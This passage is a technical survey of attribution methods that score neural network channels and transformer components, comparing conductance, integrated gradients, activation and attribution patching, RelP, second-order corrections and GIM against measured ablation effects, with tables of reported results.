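| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation alone is almost useless for predicting the effect of removing a channel. Internal influence has the wrong sign in the sentiment network because its formula leaves out the change in the input, and the numbers that encode the words in this network are mostly negative.

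The gap between the top two methods is harder to interpret. By the paper's description, each GoogLeNet figure covers the method's own top ten filters, so the four methods were tested on different filters. Pearson correlation also ignores scale. Scores twice as large as the true drops would still get a correlation of 1, so the test can't detect scores that are too large by the same factor for every filter.

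Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many filters they had to remove, starting with the highest conductance, before GoogLeNet changed its prediction. The average was 3.7, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for just five photographs. The paper gives no such count for activation times gradient.

### Choosing filters for a new classifier

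The top two methods swapped places in a second experiment. Dhamdhere and colleagues picked four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two chosen at random. They combined each filter's scores over about 30 training images per class, kept the filters with the highest totals for any class, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy on new images over all four sets, where guessing would give 20%.

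| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Activation times gradient | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

The test used about 20 images for each of 20 classes, so conductance's lead amounts to nearly 50 images at 5 filters but only about 14 at 20 filters. The lead also varied between sets. On one random set, conductance scored 88% against 68% with 5 filters. On the water vessels, activation times gradient reached only 33%, below plain activation at 38%, and internal influence scored slightly higher than conductance with 15 filters.

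This experiment measures how well the chosen filters distinguish between classes, not how much the network's output depends on them. The baseline may explain the result, though the paper doesn't test this. Activation times gradient counts a filter's whole activation, including any part that a black image would also produce. Conductance counts only the change between the black image and the photograph, which is more likely to differ between classes.

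### Do single removals favour the gradient?

Dhamdhere and colleagues don't think the 0.92 shows that activation times gradient is the better method. They argue that the test artificially favours it, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. When one filter is set to zero, the others in its layer keep their values, so the network stays fairly close to the state at which the method computes the gradient. Conductance averages over states in which the whole image has partly faded to black, so it estimates a different quantity.

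The sentiment network fits this explanation. Only max pooling, a layer of ten neurons and the output come after its filters, so the target can deviate only slightly from a linear response as a filter is gradually removed, and the correlation reaches 0.99.

The experiment also sets filters to zero, which is the baseline for activation times gradient but not for conductance. A filter whose activation stays constant along the path has a conductance of 0, even if setting it to zero would change the logit. This mismatch would lower the correlation for conductance no matter how many filters the experiment removed.

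Conductance had no advantage in either of two later tests that removed many units at once. This suggests that removing units one at a time is not the main reason for its weaker results.

### Removing many units at once

Shrikumar and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a small network for handwritten digits. The output they attributed was the top class's logit minus the mean of all the logits. In each of the network's two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image and set them all to their black-image values. They compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of the removed neurons' scores. The scores and the removal used the same baseline, unlike in the GoogLeNet test.

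| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

The size of an error depends on the scale of the logits, so only the differences between rows are informative. Conductance and the one-step gradient method had nearly the same error. Using 100 steps instead of 10 didn't reduce the errors, so numerical inaccuracy in the integral can't explain them. DeepLIFT's default settings, which use the RevealCancel rule for offsetting contributions in the dense layers, gave clearly smaller errors in the second layer.

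Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the tie, and advise against the gradient method in most cases because of saturation. The run times also need caution. Using ten times as many steps less than doubled the time for conductance, so if each step adds the same amount of time, about 500 of the 564 seconds did not depend on the number of steps. The program put only one image's steps in each batch, and the researchers say that better batching would speed it up.

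Ancona and colleagues devised a test that varies the number of inputs removed. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, its scores for those inputs add up to the drop in the output when all n are set to zero. Sensitivity-1 covers the removal of a single input, and when n is the total number of inputs, the property is completeness. None of the methods satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n in a nonlinear network, so the researchers measured how closely each one comes. For each value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs, correlated the summed scores with the actual drops, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 examples. They raised n from 1 to about 80% of the inputs, on networks for digits, photographs and film reviews.

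Scores from removing inputs one at a time correlate perfectly with the drop in output at n = 1 by construction, but this correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many inputs. In some networks, such as a digit classifier with tanh units, Input times Gradient matched the single removals more closely than the other gradient-based methods did, which supports the explanation by Dhamdhere and colleagues. In a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and correlated almost perfectly with the drops in output because the network was nearly linear.

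One of their examples shows how the ranking can change within a single image. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and single removal did not. Blanking pixels one after another in the order from single removal lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. No single pixel in the middle mattered much, but the network responded when many of them changed.

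These tests removed inputs, but the same measurement works for channels. In 2024, Shah and colleagues ran what amounts to a Sensitivity-n test on the filters of ResNet-50, removing a random 5% of them (1,136 filters) at a time. They measured the effect on the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Scores from removing single filters had a correlation of 0.34 with these effects, the best of four existing types of score. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three image networks they tested. The fourth score, which multiplies each filter's weights by their gradients, did no better than single removal. It is a close relative of activation times gradient. Because a filter's output is linear in its weights, the score equals the output times its gradient, summed over positions and taken before batch normalisation.

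COAR, a method from Shah and colleagues, fits additive scores to the effects of random removals. Its scores reached a correlation of 0.65, which accounts for only about 42% of the variation. COAR has an advantage because it learns from the same kind of removal that the test uses, but it needs 100,000 random removals for each image. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, scores fitted to removals of 10% of the filters had a correlation of 0.74 when 10% were removed and 0.68 when 15% were removed.

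The fitted scores can locate filters that matter for a specific purpose. Removing eight of ResNet-50's filters cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. Another network was trained to call any image with a small blue square an aeroplane. Removing 25 of its filters raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

The explanation by Dhamdhere and colleagues accounts for the high correlation of activation times gradient, but it doesn't imply that conductance correlates better when many filters are missing. Conductance is computed with every filter intact as the input changes from a black image to a photograph, and removing a random 5% of the filters produces a state that isn't on that path. The test also adds up scores from 49 layers, although the conductances in each layer alone sum to the full change in the target.

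More recent channel-level work has a narrower scope. In 2026 Xiong and colleagues tested LRP on pairs of channels in VGG-16, and Melander and colleagues compared groups of channels found from contributions with groups found from activations. Neither study repeats the 2018 comparison of activation times gradient with conductance. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) gives two general reasons why rankings of attribution methods remain unsettled. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, and rigorous tests by intervention often take too much computation to be practical.

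### What to put in the channel's place

The tests above treat the effect of removing a channel as the correct answer, but that effect depends on what replaces the channel. The usual replacements are zero, the channel's average over many images, and its activations on another randomly chosen image. The last is called resampling, and the experimenter averages the result over many such images.

Suppose that in the running example A's mean activation is 0 on half of all other images and 4 on the other half, so that it averages 2. With B fixed at 1, the three replacements give different effects for A:

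| Replacement for A's mean of 2 | y afterwards | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Average over images (2) | 3 | 0 |
| Resampled (0 or 4) | 0 or 9, averaging 4.5 | −1.5 |

Resampling gives A a negative effect because the final ReLU cuts off the low outcomes but not the high ones. Each figure is correct but measures a different effect, and a score with a baseline of zero should be compared only with the first.

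Shah and colleagues chose zero as the replacement value because it is common in the literature, and they report that their fitting procedure also works with other values. But zeroing a filter's weights in a ResNet leaves its channel at a fixed value that may not be 0, because batch normalisation follows each convolution and adds a constant.

A small error in the replacement value can change the result. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of their image classifiers by hand, so they knew which pixels the networks used. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. The background was a very dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Integrated gradients passed their accuracy test with this grey as the baseline and failed with pure black. Removing patches of the image, the pixel equivalent of ablation,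 also passed with grey as the replacement and failed with black.

### States the network has never seen

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the unfamiliar states created by removal distort the tests. They gave their hand-built classifier extra channels that switch on for any colour outside the planned set and feed into the count through random connections. The altered network behaves as before on normal images but unpredictably on others. They then ranked attribution methods by three removal tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the pixels the network really used. The table gives the rank correlations.

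| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to them unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting pixels, highest scores first | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deleting pixels, highest scores first | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-n performed best, while the insertion test became useless. Even without the unpredictable channels, no removal test reproduced the true ranking. The study covers pixels in artificial networks, and a trained network may react to unfamiliar inputs less erratically than random connections do. But zeroing a channel also gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, and removing 1,136 filters at once makes those inputs even less familiar. A low correlation with mass removal may therefore reflect the damaged network's unusual behavior as well as errors in the scores.

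### An impossibility theorem

Completeness doesn't guarantee that a score is informative about the network's behaviour near the actual input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

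The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input changes slightly, for example whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution score and may apply any decision rule to it. In the worst case, the rule's success rates on the two kinds of model add up to no more than 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

The proof relies on models that depend on a single input. For these, completeness and linearity fix the score as the output at the actual value minus the average output at the baseline. To construct a counterexample, one can keep the model's behaviour the same near the actual value and change it farther away until the score takes any desired value.

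For example, suppose a unit's activation a is 2 and its baseline is 0. In the first network, the target equals a. In the second, it equals (5/3)a − (8/3)ReLU(a − 1.5), which rises to 2.5 at a = 1.5 and then falls.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Target at a = 0 and at a = 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Effect of a small increase at a = 2 | rises | falls |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
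| Activation times gradient | 2 | −2 |
| Drop when the unit goes to zero | 2 | 2 |

Integrated gradients gives the channel the same score in both networks, although a small increase in the channel's activation has opposite effects on their outputs. Activation times gradient gives it different scores, but predicts the wrong sign for the effect of removing the channel in the second network. Integrated gradients predicts that effect correctly in both.

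The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of small changes that the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with a piecewise linear continuation elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. The theorem fails for linear models, because all the usual methods describe them correctly.

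The result describes the worst case over models, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded at all. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They suggest running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too fast, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the inputs that matter without false alarms.

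### Does the theorem apply to hidden layers?

Bilodeau and colleagues write about inputs, but their argument also applies to a hidden layer if its activations are treated as the inputs of the layers above. Integrated gradients along a straight line between activations is then complete and linear, as the argument requires. The same counterexamples apply to conductance, because when the target depends on only one neuron, that neuron's conductance equals the target's total change, whatever path the activation takes. The theorem also covers groups of inputs, so it applies to a channel, which is a group of neurons.

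Whether the second assumption holds depends on how far the layer is from the target. If a single linear layer follows the channels, as after global average pooling, the target is linear in the channels and the theorem doesn't apply. If the target is a single ReLU unit, as in the running example, it can level off but can't rise with a neuron in one range and fall in another, so a nonzero integrated-gradients score for a neuron always has the right sign. With several ReLU layers above the channel, the target can take the shapes used in the counterexamples. Activations near the baseline are an exception at any depth, because the baseline then lies within the range of small changes.

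The theorem concerns small changes around the actual activations, so it is a weaker objection for an analyst who plans to remove a channel entirely than for one who wants to strengthen or weaken it slightly. A positive score from integrated gradients doesn't guarantee that turning the channel up slightly will raise the target. The analyst can check whether it does for a given image with one more forward run with the channel turned up.

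## The same scores in language models

The same scores apply to transformers, which most language models are, even though they have no image grid or convolutions. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which take the place of image positions. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

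A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer applies the same neurons at every token, so one MLP neuron across all tokens corresponds directly to a channel. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head outputs a list of numbers at each token, so its score is a sum over the list. Researchers also score learned features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer's activations.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

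Activation patching is a form of ablation that takes its replacement values from a second, contrasting prompt. A common test is indirect object identification, called the name task below. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The experimenter runs the model on the contrasting prompt and stores the activations, then runs the original prompt with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. The later layers recompute, and the experimenter records the change in the target, usually the difference between the logits of the two names or the log-probability of the correct one.

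If a component does the same thing on both prompts, patching it changes nothing. The measured effects therefore reflect only how the prompts differ, here in who gave the drink, and not their shared grammar or vocabulary.

Every component needs its own run on every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

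score of component i = (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) × ∂T/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation on the original prompt and aᵢ′ is the activation on the contrasting prompt. The score is the Taylor estimate behind activation times gradient, with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. Its sign is reversed because it estimates the change in the target rather than the drop.

Each component gets one score per token. The sum of these scores estimates the effect of patching the component at all tokens at once, and positive and negative scores can cancel, as they do over image positions. To score the connection between two components, an analyst multiplies the earlier component's change by the gradient with respect to the later component's input.

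### Softmax and normalisation

An attention head assigns a number, the attention score, to each token it can read from. The softmax converts these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of what it reads from the tokens.

Suppose a head gives one token an attention score of 5 and another a score of 0. The first token's weight is 0.993, and the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is 0.0066. If the contrasting prompt changes the first token's score from 5 to −5, its weight falls by 0.987, but the one-step estimate is a fall of 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066. This saturation affects any head that puts nearly all its weight on one token.

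The gradient can also vanish because several tokens hold the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to attention score j as

∂T/∂(score j) = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sₖ is the weight of token k and gₖ is the target's gradient with respect to that weight. If all the tokens with sizeable weights contribute equally, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are 0 and so is the gradient. For example, if two tokens with the same content have weights of 0.5 each, lowering one score moves the weight to the other token and leaves the output unchanged. Only lowering both scores has an effect. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. Patching a single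 attention score would show no effect here either, so the gradient agrees with the measurement, but both miss the joint effect.

Normalisation layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before it enters other layers. Suppose the stream has two entries, x = 4 and y = 3, written by different components. The layer divides both by the vector's length, √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the target is the first output, 4/5 = 0.8. Patching x to 0 lowers the target by 0.8. But raising x also raises the divisor, so the slope with respect to x is only 0.072, and the one-step estimate of the drop is 4 × 0.072 = 0.288.

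### Integrated gradients between two prompts

Averaging the gradient along the path from one prompt's activation to the other's accounts for both kinds of curvature. The analyst can change the activation of one component at a time or of all components together.

If one component moves while the others keep their original values, the score approaches the exact activation patching effect as the number of steps grows. If all the components move together, each score also includes part of their interaction. This is why A's score was 4.5 in the two-channel network, although removing A lowers y by 3.

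Moving components separately takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 steps for each of its 1,024 heads. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days for one task. Moving everything together takes only 10 backward passes per prompt, however many heads the model has. Circuit studies use this faster version, called EAP-IG, although it doesn't estimate the effect of patching a single component.

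### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. This requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching. The table gives the rules for each type of layer and where the researchers applied them.

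| Layer | Rule | Used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant | All models |
| GELU or SiLU nonlinearity | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant | All models |
| Linear | Rule 0, epsilon rule or gamma rule | Rule 0 in all models |
| Product of two activations | Pass half the usual gradient to each factor | Qwen2 and Gemma2 only |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants | Not used |

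In the normalisation example, treating the divisor as a constant 5 gives x a slope of 0.2 and an estimated drop of 0.8, which is correct. It gives y a score of 0, although patching y to 0 would raise the target from 0.8 to 1. The rule ignores any effect that a component has only by rescaling the others.

GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of the ReLU that dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −1, GELU has a slope of −0.08, but its ratio of output to input is 0.16, so the two methods can give scores with opposite signs.

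The rule for products prevents double counting. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 determines two factors, 12 and 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180, but input times gradient gives 360 because it counts the full effect once through each factor.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs for the name task. Each cell of the table gives the Pearson correlation for attribution patching, then the one for RelP.

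| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
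| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Nanda had already reported that attribution patching fails at GPT-2 small's first MLP layer and in the residual stream, where activations are large and normalisation makes the linear estimate inaccurate. For attention outputs the gains are mostly small, and in GPT-2 small the plain gradient did slightly better. Both methods did much worse on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, than on most of the others.

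The theory doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the ratio for a nonlinearity is its average slope between zero and the actual input, whereas a patch moves the input to its value on the other prompt. The evidence for using RelP in patching therefore comes from measurements like these, and the correlations come from a single task.

A second test used learned features in Pythia-70M and prompts about subject-verb agreement. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring features, set the rest to their average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Features selected with RelP preserved about as much performance as those selected with integrated gradients using 10 steps. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

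### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let d = a′ − a be the change that the patch makes to a component's activation, and let g be the gradient at a. Then

T(a + d) − T(a) = g·d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder

The left side is the activation patching effect, and g·d is the attribution patching estimate, so the error of attribution patching is ½ dᵀHd plus the remainder. H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the gradient changes with the activation. The gradient goes from g to roughly g + Hd over the patch, so its average is roughly g + ½Hd. Multiplying this average by d gives the two terms g·d and ½ dᵀHd.

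H is too large to compute in full, but the correction only requires the product Hd. To compute Hd, the program treats d as fixed and differentiates the single number g·d with respect to the activation, which takes one more backward pass.

The remainder grows with the cube of the size of the patch, so a large patch can make the correction overshoot. Dividing the patch into K steps and correcting each one reduces the remainder per step by a factor of K³, so the bound on the total remainder over all K steps falls by a factor of K². In the normalisation example, where the true drop is 0.8, the estimate improves from 0.288 without correction to 0.564 with a one-step correction and 0.774 with two steps.

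The curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of an MLP neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%.

They tested the correction on attention heads, using the name task, factual questions, and a year task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For integrated gradients, they changed one head at a time, in 10 steps.

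| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
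| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | Not run |

The five-step correction is about as accurate as integrated gradients. Across nine tasks, the two were statistically tied on seven, and the correction was more accurate on two. On the name task with Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the one-step correction more than doubles the error, but Zhang and Wang report that three or more steps fix the problem.

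On factual questions, no method closely matches activation patching. Curvature may not fully explain the gap. Integrated gradients for one head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M's name task its error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Either the target changes so abruptly along the path that 35 steps are too few, or the estimates differ from the measured effects for some other reason.

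There is also reason for caution about the claim that the correction works at 8 billion parameters when integrated gradients doesn't. Zhang and Wang count 10 backward passes per head for both methods in the last two columns. According to their appendix, the correction is faster because they compute a single product Hd for all the heads together and then extract each head's part. But if d includes every head's change, each part also contains interactions between heads, which the single-head derivation leaves out. The fast version would then have the same weakness as integrated gradients when all components change together.

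Zhang and Wang left RelP out of the comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so it isn't known which of the two methods is more accurate.

The correction can change which heads an analyst would pick. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, while the one-step correction estimates 0.404 and ranks it 12th. For learned features in two layers of GPT-2, the correction reduced the average error by over 80%, but attribution patching already had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects, so there was little to improve.

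Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Computing the score requires the same product Hd as the correction, so it saves little work on one-step corrections. It is more useful for deciding which components to correct with extra steps or measure exactly.

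### GIM and the choice of metric

Edin and colleagues' Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) estimates what happens when many interacting components change together. It makes three changes to the backward pass. Like RelP, it treats the divisors in normalisation layers as constants and halves the gradient for each factor of a product. To address attention self-repair, it also divides the attention scores by 2 before computing the softmax's gradient. This evens out the weights, so that 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. If the first two tokens hold the same information, the gradient for either depends on the contrast with the third, which now has a larger weight.

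The change to the softmax seems to matter least. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on yes-or-no questions, removing the highest-scoring input tokens changed the output by an average of 0.72 on a relative scale. The average fell to 0.49 without the constant divisors and to 0.47 without the halving, but stayed at 0.72 without the change to the softmax.

A public benchmark tests how well methods find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It keeps the connections a method scores highest, patches the others, and measures what share of the model's performance remains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for attribution patching. Values above 1 are possible because a circuit without the connections that hurt performance can do better than the full model.

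GIM only matched EAP-IG on a second metric, which ranks connections by absolute score and measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, and that this advantage is lost when the ranking ignores the sign. They also object that the metric penalises a method for finding harmful connections, because a large negative score puts those connections in the circuit.

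Zhang and Wang checked GIM against patching one head at a time. GIM had a larger error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's name task, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M that covered all the attention heads instead of only the top five, GIM had the lower error, 2.6% compared with 4.4%.

The two kinds of test favor different attributions. When two tokens hold the same information, patching either attention score alone has no effect, so a method that gives both a large attribution is wrong by that standard. But a circuit that leaves out both will fail, so the same attributions are useful for choosing a circuit. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction was much more accurate than GIM for single heads, but GIM scored as high or higher on the benchmark's first metric for all six combinations of model and task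 that both papers report. On the name task with Gemma-2-2B, GIM scored 3.54 and the correction scored 2.15.

### Circuit tracing

The methods above approximate a nonlinear network. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead build a replacement model in which the scores are exact. They train features to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. For a given prompt, they then fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output.

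With these values fixed, everything between one active feature and the next is linear. Whether a later feature is active therefore depends on a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations, plus biases and error terms. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times the weight that connects it to the later feature. This decomposition is exact and needs no Taylor approximation. The same is true of the two-channel network if the target is the sum inside the ReLU.

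The weights apply only to one prompt, because they include that prompt's attention weights. The method shows what moved along each attention route but not why the heads attended where they did. If "John" appears twice and a head attends to the first mention, the features that caused it to attend there get no credit. The error terms are also unexplained, and they can be important. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested Pythia-70M with a different kind of learned feature, removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the model's performance.

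A feature's exact contribution in the replacement model also isn't the effect of removing that feature from the original model. Removing it could change the attention weights and divisors, and could switch other features on or off, so researchers still need to test a traced circuit by intervening in the original network.

### Adding a few exact measurements

Activation patching is too slow to apply to every component, but a program can use it on some of them and learn from the errors it finds. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version of this idea Guided-AP. On a single prompt, it has three steps:

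1. Compute attribution patching estimates for all components.
2. Measure the exact effects of a small sample that includes components with both large and small estimates, and add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate.
3. Spend the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

This works when most of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. If the sampled estimates are too low by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, the program raises all the unmeasured ones by 0.2, and the outlier of 2 doesn't affect the correction.

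In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements for the 14,336 neurons of a layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On a subset of the prompts, its errors were also lower than those of the second-order correction and integrated gradients at the settings tested. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the result was worse than no correction in eight of nine settings.

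The correction mostly helps with the many small effects. Both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy found the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so an analyst who only wants a short list gains little from the correction.

Errors in the estimates also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can be used to correct the estimate of a component's average effect on others. On questions of fact, this correction reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79% in two models, but on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. For these averages, the program had measured only heads with large estimates, and Zhang and colleagues consider the failure consistent with that biased selection.
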